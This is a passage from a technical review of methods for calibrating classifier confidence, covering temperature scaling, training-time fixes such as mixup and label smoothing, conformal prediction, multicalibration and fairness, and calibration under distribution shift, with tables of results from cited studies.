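| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already uses dropout | Many passes per input |
| Bayesian last layers | A second stage of training | Repeated sampling of the last layers |
| Gaussian-process output layer | Fitting the process and its reference examples | A comparison with the reference examples |
| Temperature scaling | Held-out labels, one number to fit | One division per logit |

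Tuning can take considerable effort. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best smoothing strength ranged from 1% for photos of house numbers to 9% for CIFAR-100, and a small change in strength could raise the ECE a lot. On CIFAR-10, the best strength also fell as the training set grew, so a team that collected more data would have to tune again. Most of these methods also require retraining, so someone using another organisation's finished model cannot apply them.

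### When classes overlap

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) gives the strongest theoretical argument for changing the training. It describes data on which temperature scaling must fail, even if it can use the true probabilities to choose the temperature.

In the simplest example, the input is a single number and the $k$ classes come in pairs. Each class fills an interval of length 1. The second interval of a pair starts a distance $\alpha$ after the first, so a share $1-\alpha$ of each class overlaps with its partner. Inside the overlap the two classes are equally likely, so the correct probability is 50% for each.

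Chidambaram and Ge assume that the network has fitted its training examples completely, so that on each one the correct class has a much larger logit than the rest and the remaining logits are close together. In networks they trained on CIFAR-10, the largest logit averaged 14.6 and the second largest 0.4. They also assume that the correct class's logit changes little close to a training example. A new input in the overlap then gets roughly the logits of a nearby training example, which may by chance belong to either class of the pair.

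They measure error as the extra log loss compared with reporting the true probabilities. After the best possible temperature scaling, it is at least of the order of

$$\left(1 - \alpha - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\log k$$

A uniform guess over all classes also has an error of order $\log k$. So with substantial overlap and many classes, the corrected network does no better than guessing, up to a constant factor.

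In a simplified case, 100 classes form pairs that overlap completely, and all logits except the largest are equal. The best temperature gives 50% to the top class and 0.5% to each of the other 99. The top class's probability is correct, but the remaining 50% should all go to its partner, which the equal logits don't distinguish from the 98 impossible classes. The extra log loss is 2.3, compared with 3.9 for a uniform guess.

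In the same case, whether the model is calibrated depends on the definition. The top answer has 50% confidence and is right half the time, so the ECE is zero. The failure appears only under multiclass calibration, which considers the whole list of probabilities. The theorem is about temperature scaling, and another kind of recalibration after training could repair the failure. For example, matrix scaling can raise the partner's logit whenever a class comes out on top, which would give both classes 50%.

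Corrections to the network's outputs can't solve this problem when the overlap is partial. If $\alpha = 0.5$, half the inputs are ambiguous and half are clear, and the network is right 75% of the time. If its logits look the same in both regions, the best any correction can do is report 75% confidence in the top answer for every input. Those reports are calibrated, but they don't distinguish answers that are certain from answers that have a 50% chance of being right. Only a change to the network itself can recover that distinction.

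Mixup can make this change because a blend that lands in the overlap may come from training examples of either class. Chidambaram and Ge proved that the best prediction at any point where blends land is the average weight of each class in those blends. In the overlap, these averages should be close to 50% for each class. A network trained with this objective can be well calibrated on data where temperature scaling fails.

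The proof uses a modified mixup that blends one more example than the input has dimensions, which is two for the intervals above but 3,073 for a small colour photo. Chidambaram and Ge call this unreasonable in practice and conjecture that ordinary mixup, which blends two, is enough for real networks. Their experiments give the conjecture some support. They mislabelled some training images in standard datasets, which makes the classes overlap, and found that ordinary mixup did significantly better than ordinary training on several measures of calibration.

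The assumption that a model fits its training data completely is plausible for a network that passes over 50,000 photos 200 times, but much less so for a model that sees most of its data once. For such a model, log loss alone favors learning the 50% split.

### Better before recalibration, worse after

Wang and colleagues raised the most damaging objection to changing the labels or the loss. They trained image networks on three datasets and a text network on news articles, using ordinary log loss, label smoothing, focal loss, or a penalty on the size of the logits. For each of the last three, they chose the strength that gave the lowest ECE on the test data, which favours those methods. They then fitted a temperature to every network on held-out data. The table gives the average ECE over five runs, before and after temperature scaling.

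| Data | Log loss | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.0% → 0.7% | 1.8% → 1.4% | 1.9% → 1.2% | 1.0% → 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% → 1.0% | 2.7% → 2.5% | 2.9% → 2.7% | 3.0% → 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.5% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 1.4% | 8.1% → 3.9% | 2.3% → 2.1% |
| News articles | 20.8% → 3.1% | 5.9% → 5.2% | 13.3% → 2.7% | 3.8% → 3.8% |

Before temperature scaling, ordinary log loss is the worst of the four on every dataset. After scaling, it is the best on house numbers and CIFAR-10, level with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, and slightly behind the logit penalty on the news articles. With histogram binning instead, log loss has the lowest average ECE on all four datasets, though some of the differences are within the noise.

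The fitted temperatures help explain the pattern. They were between 1.8 and 4.2 for log loss but close to 1 for label smoothing. Smoothing had already matched the average confidence to the average accuracy, so temperature scaling changed little. A single temperature can't fix the remaining errors, which included overconfidence on the less certain predictions.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the penalties erase the difference between easy and hard examples. They recorded the point in training after which the network always classified each image correctly, and treated images learned late as hard. With log loss, the largest logits were widely spread, and easy and hard images remained partly distinguishable. Label smoothing and the logit penalty each squeezed the logits into a narrow range where easy and hard images looked much the same, and recalibration can't restore the lost difference.

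If this is right, these methods adjust the overall level of confidence without learning which inputs deserve it, which is the same fault their supporters find in recalibration. They also lose information, which would hurt abstention because it needs a good ranking of answers by confidence. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that most methods for improving confidence make it harder to detect wrong answers. Similarly, Minderer and colleagues found that label smoothing no longer helped once they fitted a temperature.

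Some of the methods also reduce accuracy. At the strength with the lowest ECE, focal loss reduced accuracy on the news articles from 73% to 59%. A developer who planned to recalibrate would choose weaker settings, and these can work. The mildest focal loss tested gave the lowest ECE on the news articles after temperature scaling.

Wang and colleagues then tried the opposite of focal loss, $-(1+p)^{\gamma}\log p$, which gives more weight to examples on which the network is already confident. As expected, it generally made overconfidence worse. But after temperature scaling, it gave a lower ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than ordinary log loss. It didn't help on images of house numbers, and the results with histogram binning were mixed, so the experiment supports the claim that initial overconfidence can be harmless more than it supports training for overconfidence.

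These experiments used small networks and didn't include mixup, so they don't contradict Chidambaram and Ge. Most photos in CIFAR-10 have an obvious right answer, and there it seems best to train with log loss and correct the confidence afterwards. When classes overlap, the network may have to learn the overlap during training.

### Do the 2026 methods beat a recalibrated network?

Given Wang and colleagues' results, a new training method has to be compared with an ordinary network that was trained well and then recalibrated. Xie and colleagues compare their anchoring method with twelve others on image networks, but none of their tables includes temperature scaling. These are some of their ECE results for a ResNet-50.

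| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 3.4% | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Label smoothing | 3.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Mixup | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Focal loss | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Early anchoring | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Anchoring is clearly the best of these, and its accuracy on the three datasets was the same as with log loss or up to one percentage point higher. It also cut the ECE of Llama3-8B, a language model fine-tuned on hard school science questions, from 17.2% to 3.6%. But temperature scaling reduced the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 1.3% in Guo and colleagues' experiments and 1.4% in Wang and colleagues'. The comparison is rough because the networks and the number of groups differed, but it leaves open whether anchoring improves on temperature scaling.

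Xie and colleagues also tried a later, more accurate network as the anchor. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy from 77.7% to 78.1% but raised the ECE from 1.3% to 6.2%. They prefer the early anchor. Berta and colleagues' argument for refining first is a reason to try the late anchor and fit a temperature afterwards. Xie and colleagues already had the data to do this, since they used held-out labelled images to choose the anchor.

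Kalampalikis and colleagues compare joint training with recalibration, and they report ECE as well as a proper loss, log loss, on the test images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Matrix scaling | 90.7% | 0.28 | 46.4% | 19.10 |
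| Label smoothing | 90.1% | 0.43 | 65.8% | 1.58 |
| Joint training, last layer | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

On CIFAR-10, matrix scaling after training is clearly the best, and joint training only matches temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, joint training has a large lead, but over weak baselines. Matrix scaling failed to converge, and temperature scaling left an ECE of 19%, so far above the usual 1 or 2% that the temperature was probably badly fitted. The uncorrected ResNet-101 classified only 65% of images correctly, while Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101 reached 78% on the same dataset with ordinary log loss.

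Kalampalikis and colleagues also tuned the learning rates for joint training and lowered them on a schedule, but gave the ordinary networks one fixed starting rate. The tuning may explain some of the 5-point gain in accuracy and the accompanying drop in log loss.

The case for joint training is stronger where recalibration is inconvenient. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained one network to recognise 40 facial attributes, such as big lips. Temperature scaling would ordinarily need a separate temperature for each attribute, while joint training needed none. Joint training also had higher accuracy and a lower Brier score than temperature scaling on 32 of the 40 attributes, though the average Brier scores were close, at 0.14 and 0.15.

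A fair test would give an ordinary network and one trained with the new method the same tuning, recalibrate both with a method at least as good as structured matrix scaling, and compare them on a proper loss. Both need recalibrating because a network that already looks calibrated may still improve. Neither 2026 paper reports such a test, so for now the evidence for training-time methods is strongest where classes overlap or where a developer has no labels to spare for recalibration.

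## The case for statistical guarantees around the model

All the methods so far try to make a network's probabilities accurate, but none can prove that the probability for a particular input is right. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites proofs that, without assumptions about the data, there are hard limits on what can be guaranteed about the average outcome for an individual input. For a yes-or-no outcome, that average is the true probability. Supporters of the fourth view therefore guarantee something about what the whole system reports instead of trying to certify the network. For example, they might guarantee that 90% of the system's lists of possible answers contain the right one.

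The usual method for this is conformal prediction, which works with any classifier, however it was trained or recalibrated. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists uses in medical imaging, language models and robotics.

### Split conformal prediction

Vovk, Gammerman and others developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s, and the simpler split version followed in 2002. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the split version in general form. For a classifier it works like this:

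1. Train the classifier on one part of the data, then leave it alone.
2. Choose a score that is high when a label fits a case badly. *Distributed Conformal Prediction via Message Passing* (2025) uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the label. A probability of 80% gives a score of 0.22, and 4% gives 3.22.
3. Compute the score of the correct label for each of the $n$ cases in the calibration set.
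4. Sort these scores and take the one in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, where $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage. This score is the threshold.
5. For a new case, report every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, because 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900. Suppose that score is 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. The prediction set for a brain scan then contains every class with a probability of at least 10%. The scan from the beginning, with probabilities of 80%, 12%, 4% and 4%, gets the set "glioma or meningioma". A scan with 97% for glioma gets "glioma" alone.

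The probabilities don't have to be calibrated. If the classifier is overconfident, it will sometimes give the correct label a very low probability in the calibration set. This raises the threshold, so more labels enter the sets.

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Independent random draws from one population have this property. Scoring the correct label for the new case and the 999 calibration cases would give 1,000 scores. If no two scores tie, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. It is among them exactly when it is no higher than the 900th smallest calibration score, which is the condition for the correct label to be in the set.

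The coverage here is therefore exactly 90%. For other sizes of calibration set, rounding the position up raises the coverage slightly. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without ties, coverage lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$, or 90% to 90.1% for 999 cases. Ties can push it higher. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the position for a 90% target is beyond the end of the list, so the method has to report every label.

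Exchangeability fails if the classifier has trained on the calibration cases, because their scores would be unusually low. Full conformal prediction avoids setting data aside by adding the new case to the training data and retraining the model once for each possible answer. That uses the data better but takes far more computation. The guarantee doesn't hold for either version if the new cases come from a different population.

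### What 90% coverage leaves open

A useless classifier can satisfy the guarantee. If it assigns each of the four classes a probability of 25% for every scan, all the scores tie and every set contains all four labels, so coverage is 100%. A better classifier produces smaller sets, so a coverage figure means little without their average size. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, since a bad score can make the sets needlessly large.

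The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. With 999 cases and no ties, 95% of calibration sets give coverage between about 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, the range is about 83% to 95%. Nearly half of calibration sets give less than 90%. Long and colleagues describe a stricter, two-level guarantee, in which the target must hold for all but a small share of calibration sets. To get at least 90% coverage from 95% of calibration sets, a team with 999 cases would use about the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th.

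The more serious problem for a patient is that the guarantee averages over cases. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but wrong for all those under 25. If one patient in twenty is that young and the predictions are right for everyone else, the 95% guarantee holds. Similarly, a scan reader with 90% coverage could miss every pituitary tumour if a tenth of the scans showed one.

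The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets of each size. Suppose half the scans get a single label, which is right 82% of the time, and the other half get longer lists, which contain the right label 98% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but a radiologist who sees the single label "glioma" and assumes it has a 90% chance of being right will be overconfident.

### No useful guarantee for every input

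Ideally, coverage would be at least 90% for each individual scan. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if every exact input has zero probability of appearing, no method can guarantee this for every possible population and still be useful.

The proof takes any scan and any label, such as "pituitary tumour", and alters the population slightly, so that this exact scan turns up once in a billion cases and always shows a pituitary tumour. A sample of a thousand cases will almost certainly not contain it, so the method can't distinguish the altered population from the original. But its guarantee has to hold for the altered population too, so it must include "pituitary tumour" in the set for this scan at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other label, so on average the set must contain at least 3.6 of the four labels. That is no better than ignoring the scan and listing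 all four labels 90% of the time and none the rest. When the answer is a number instead of a class, the prediction interval must have infinite expected length.

Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one group containing 10% of patients, they would affect only 5% of that group. But 99.5% intervals are usually very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

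The trouble comes from demanding coverage for every conceivable group. If the groups are fixed in advance and don't overlap, a team can calculate a separate threshold for each one from that group's calibration cases, and the ordinary proof then applies within each group. But each threshold then rests on less data. A thousand calibration cases divided among 50 hospitals leave 20 for each, and coverage at a single hospital would typically be about six percentage points off. A team can also set a threshold for each true class, which would protect coverage for the pituitary tumours.

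### Multicalibration

Prediction sets don't give a hospital the probability of each answer, and groups can overlap, since a patient can be both over 65 and diabetic. Multicalibration addresses both problems by requiring probabilities to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination. In the paper's example, a lender gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. That probability can be perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, even though the lender uses it to deny loans to all the members who would repay.

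For a forecast $f$ and a list of groups, multicalibration requires

$$\bigl|\,P(Y = 1 \mid x \in G,\ f(x) = v) - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

for every group $G$ on the list and every forecast value $v$, with an allowance for values that few members of the group receive. The list can contain any group that a simple rule can pick out, such as every combination of four attributes. This limits the grouping loss described earlier, but only where the hidden differences follow the groups on the list.

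The repair algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can start from 50% for everyone. A team can also apply the same steps to an existing model's probabilities:

1. Divide the forecasts into narrow bands.
2. For each group and each band, compare the average forecast with the actual rate among the group's members in that band.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the forecasts of all those members by the difference.
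4. Repeat until no sufficiently large group and band needs a shift.

Suppose a hospital uses a risk score to choose which patients get a follow-up visit, a use that *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) also describes. The score is 30% for everyone, and the four kinds of patient below are equally common. The groups on the list are the over-65s, the under-65s, the diabetics and the non-diabetics.

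| Patients | Actual rate | Original score | After repair by age | After repair by diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, diabetic | 50% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Over 65, not diabetic | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Under 65, diabetic | 30% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Under 65, not diabetic | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The original score gives every patient a 30% risk, which matches the average rate, so it is calibrated overall. But 40% of the over-65s have the event and only 20% of the under-65s, so the algorithm raises the older group's scores by 10 points and lowers the younger group's by 10. Among diabetics, the actual rate is 50% for the older patients, who now score 40%, and 30% for the younger ones, who now score 20%. Correcting these scores and those of the non-diabetics makes the scores right for all four groups.

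The algorithm has to stop because every repair brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities. If a repair shifts a share $w$ of the population by a gap $\delta$, it lowers the average squared error by $w\delta^2$. In the table, the Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.20 and then to 0.19. Suppose a team starts from 50% for everyone, knows the actual rates exactly, and ignores gaps below 5 points and categories below 1% of the population. Each repair then lowers the error by at least 0.000025. The average squared distance from the true probabilities is at most 0.25 at the start, so there can be no more than 10,000 repairs.

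For the same reason, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove. But it guarantees calibration only for the groups on the list. If the actual rates in the table had been 50%, 10%, 10% and 50%, each of the four groups would have averaged 30%. The algorithm would have changed nothing, although every patient's score was wrong by 20 points. To find the error, the hospital would have had to list the over-65 diabetics as a separate group.

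A long list of groups is more of a problem for computation than for data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* cites a result for finite lists in which the number of cases needed grows with only the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the inverse cube of the permitted error. Going from a thousand groups to a million would about double the data needed, while halving the permitted error would take about eight times as much. However, searching a rich collection of groups for one that needs repair is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists consider intractable in general. Measuring the multicalibration error of a given model can take even more computation than learning a multicalibrated one. The strong form of the requirement is also hard to meet with many classes, because of the same shortage of data that makes multiclass calibration difficult.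 *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls it practically infeasible with more than a few classes and proposes weaker versions.

### Does it improve on ordinary training?

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest academic test, with 40,000 experiments on eight datasets of tables, images and text. The experiments covered ten kinds of model, from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. Repairing a model requires labelled cases that could have been used to train it, so Hansen and colleagues also trained the unrepaired models on those cases.

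*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* reports that models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, without any further correction. Multicalibration helped models that were poorly calibrated to start with, as well as some of the larger image and language models, but ordinary recalibration sometimes achieved much the same. This fits the argument that good training leaves no easy improvements, since shifting the forecasts for a simple group is an easy adjustment that a flexible model has probably already made.

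*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable account from Meta, where the method makes over a million predictions a second. Users don't have to list the groups. Boosted decision trees use each case's features and the model's current forecast to find regions where the forecast is off. The corrected forecast then goes into another round, and this repeats until the loss on held-out data stops falling.

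Tax and colleagues replaced Platt scaling with MCGrad on 27 boosted-tree models in live use, and 24 performed significantly better. On 120 other models, MCGrad improved log loss for 89% and expected calibration error (ECE) for 86%. The median model's ECE fell by 54%, but its log loss fell by only 1.4%. Some models got worse. In most of the cases that Tax and colleagues investigated, the cause was a mistake in how engineers had specified the training and test data.

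They also compared methods on 11 public datasets, measuring error as the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. The table shows the average reduction in that error, first for a very large collection of automatically generated groups and then for a short list of groups chosen in advance.

| Method | Generated groups | Chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Boosted trees given the chosen groups | 12% | 51% |
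| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The older multicalibration methods worked for the groups they were given and did little for the rest. But the base model in these tests was logistic regression, which can't represent most interactions between features, so adding boosted trees would have improved it for reasons unrelated to calibration. The live tests are more convincing because those models already used boosted trees. Even there, MCGrad improved the ranking of cases on 24 of the 27 models, whereas Platt scaling normally leaves the order unchanged. Part of the gain therefore comes from extracting more information from the features, and training the original model further might have extracted some of it too.

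### Calibration in each group and equal error rates

Many people expect a fair system to make each kind of error equally often in every group. This usually conflicts with calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine forecasts for ten winter days in two cities. The forecast chance of rain is 80% every day in City A, where it rains on eight days, and 20% every day in City B, where it rains on two. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the mayor of City A complains that sunny days there got an 80% chance of rain, while sunny days in City B got 20%. If people cancel outdoor events whenever rain is more likely than not, City A cancels on every sunny day and City B on none.

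Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that this conflict is almost unavoidable. They considered a condition called balance, under which people who turn out to have the event get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who turn out not to have it. Let $b$ be the share of a group that has the event, $m_1$ the average score of those who have it, and $m_0$ the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average equals $b$:

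$$b\,m_1 + (1-b)\,m_0 = b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_0 = \frac{b}{1-b}\,(1-m_1)$$

If two groups have different rates $b$ but the same $m_0$ and $m_1$, the equation can hold for both only when $m_1 = 1$ and $m_0 = 0$. Calibration and balance are therefore compatible only if the groups have equal rates or the forecasts are perfect. More data can't remove the conflict while the outcome remains uncertain.

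Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue for calibration when the purpose is to inform people accurately. For example, Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and lowering their predicted risk to equalise error rates would mislead them. The researchers accept that equal error rates can be the better aim when groups differ because of past injustice, such as when lower salaries make it harder for one group to repay loans.

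A system can also keep its probabilities calibrated and pursue fairness when it turns them into decisions. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) does this for overlapping groups defined by race and gender by adjusting the decision rule applied to an existing model's predictions. In a test on census data from Pennsylvania, the adjusted decisions quickly came close to meeting the fairness constraints, even without a step to make the underlying model multicalibrated. The lender in the mortgage example could likewise approve some applicants at a lower probability of repayment without misstating that probability.

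## Does calibration survive a change in the data?

When the data change, a model's accuracy usually falls faster than its confidence. Suppose a model that reads brain scans is right on 96% of sharp scans, with an average confidence of 95%. The hospital then buys a scanner that produces blurrier images. If accuracy drops to 80% but average confidence drops only to 91%, the model, which was well calibrated on sharp scans, is now overconfident by 11 percentage points.

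Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network stays calibrated when the data changes, because log loss penalises misplaced confidence only on the images the network trains on. Recalibration doesn't ensure it either. A correction fitted on sharp scans assigns the same confidence to a sharp scan and a blurry one if their logits are the same, even if the network is right far less often on blurry scans.

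Calibration can fail even when accuracy does not drop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a classifier that stays 90% accurate on shifted data while its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 3% to 15%.

### New class frequencies

The easiest change to correct for is label shift, in which some classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. In the clinic example at the beginning, tumours fell from half of all scans to a tenth. For two classes, the correction adds a constant to the log-odds:

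$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $p$ is the original probability of a tumour, $p'$ is the corrected one, and $\pi$ is the share of scans with a tumour. A reported probability of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. The fall in $\pi$ from a half to a tenth adds −2.20, which leaves −0.81, or 31%. Temperature scaling couldn't make this correction, because dividing the logits by a positive number can't move a probability across 50%. With more than two classes, the hospital multiplies each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one.

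The correction needs no labelled scans from the new clinic, but it does require calibrated original probabilities and the new frequencies, either known or estimated.

### New inputs

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance of each label for any given input stays the same. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each calibration case more heavily if cases like it have become more common. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one case. Then

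$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] = \sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,\ell\,]$$

where the weight $w(x)$ is $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$. The average loss for a given input, $\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]$, is the same in both populations because the labels behave the same way. A temperature that minimises the weighted loss on old data therefore also minimises the expected loss on new data. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves this for calibration losses, and *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites work on importance weighting going back to Shimodaira in 2000.

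Suppose a calibration set has 900 sharp scans and 100 blurry ones, and the classifier reports 90% confidence on all of them. It is right on 95% of the sharp scans and 60% of the blurry ones, for an overall accuracy of 91.5%, so the 90% looks about right. In a clinic where half the scans are blurry, it would be right only 77.5% of the time. Weighting each calibration scan by its type's share in the clinic divided by its share in the calibration set (0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for sharp scans and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for blurry ones) gives the same 77.5%.

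Large weights make the estimate unreliable because a few cases dominate it. A common measure of the effective sample size is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is 360 for these 1,000 scans. If the calibration set had only 10 blurry scans, each would get a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. If it had none, weighting couldn't help, because the old data would contain no information about blurry scans.

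The weights are also usually unknown. One way to estimate them is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of each, an input that gets a probability $d$ of being new has a weight of $d/(1-d)$. A probability of 98% gives a weight of 49, and 99% gives 99, so a one-point error roughly doubles the weight. The correction therefore depends on the second classifier being calibrated at very high confidence. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that if weighting fails, this doesn't prove that the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, since the estimated weights may be wrong.

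Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, question whether the two populations have to match so closely. They prove that the accuracy behind each confidence score stays the same if and only if the inputs that receive that score have the same average true probability before and after the shift. If the classifier above were right equally often on the sharp and blurry scans it scored at 90% confidence, a change in their proportions wouldn't affect its accuracy at that score.

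Dong and colleagues turned this into a training method that uses labelled old data and unlabelled new data. A second output layer estimates the true probability for each input. Among inputs with similar confidence, the loss penalises any difference between the average estimate on the old data and the average estimate on the new data. They used three collections of digits, training on two and testing on the third. The table gives the ECE of a small network.

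| Method | MNIST (handwritten) | USPS (postal) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.3% | 22.9% | 61.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 27.7% | 22.7% | 61.3% |
| Importance weighting | 26.9% | 21.8% | 63.7% |
| Distributionally robust learning | 22.3% | 15.5% | 23.7% |
| Calibration on blended images | 9.1% | 8.9% | 52.4% |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 8.5% | 8.1% | 21.5% |
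| Calibration with labels from the new data | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Importance weighting hardly helped, probably because photos of house numbers and scans of handwriting overlap so little. The new method did much better, but its second layer learns only from labels from the old data, so its estimates for new inputs may be unreliable for the same reason as the classifier's.

Labels from the new data helped far more than any of these techniques. Even a few may be enough, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work in which 50 labelled examples recovered most of the lost calibration. But simulations by Roelofs and colleagues showed that 50 examples are far too few to check the result.

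### ImageNet-C and the 2019 comparison

Many tests of calibration on changed images use ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this dataset, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photos in four families: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each type has five severities, which gives 75 test sets, and every photo keeps its original label. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because a network that has learned to handle one kind of blur may still fail on another. The benchmark measures average performance on common corruptions, so it doesn't measure how a network performs under deliberate attack.

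In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used corruptions of this kind in what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks on 80 combinations of corruption type and severity. They also rotated and moved handwritten digits, gave a text classifier posts from newsgroups it hadn't been trained on, and scrambled some of the features in a dataset of 37 million online ads. For temperature scaling, they fitted every temperature on uncorrupted data.

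| Method | Performance as the shift grew |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | Best on images and text, and on ads at most levels of scrambling |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Better than temperature scaling on images; best Brier score on heavily scrambled ads |
| Temperature scaling | Better than no correction on images, worse on ads |
| Bayesian or dropout last layer | Worse than no correction on images and text |
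| Variational inference, which learns a spread for every weight | Best on handwritten digits, but very hard to train on the larger datasets |

Every method's calibration got worse as the shift grew, and methods that were well calibrated on familiar data usually did not stay that way on shifted data. Temperature scaling had a low ECE under mild damage and a much higher one under severe damage. Testing only on small problems, such as the digits, can mislead. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits and the best Brier score on heavily altered ones, but this ranking didn't hold on the other datasets.

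The ensembles' advantage didn't come only from their size. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under moderate or severe damage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of 50. On text, only the ensembles were consistently less certain about unfamiliar newsgroups than about familiar ones, as one would want. These results were good evidence for building uncertainty into the model, although ensembles also became less calibrated as the shift grew.

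### Newer image models

In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared three older models (ResNet, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). They tested the models on ordinary ImageNet photos, 95 damaged versions of that set that included four extra kinds of corruption, and two other collections of real photos, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-V2 follows ImageNet's original collection method, and ImageNet-A consists of photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

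Temperature scaling removed most of the newer models' underconfidence on ordinary photos. The older ViT had less room to improve, and its ECE fell from 3.8% to 2.1%. As the damage to the images became more severe, the older models' ECE rose, as in 2019, but the newer models' ECE fell even though they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

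Hekler and colleagues explain this as two errors offsetting each other. A shift in the data raises confidence relative to accuracy, which first corrects an underconfident model and only later makes it overconfident. The made-up figures below illustrate the effect in one network, with and without temperature scaling.

| Photos | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Gap | Confidence after scaling | Gap |
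|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% | 77% | −9 | 86% | 0 |
| Damaged | 66% | 65% | −1 | 75% | +9 |

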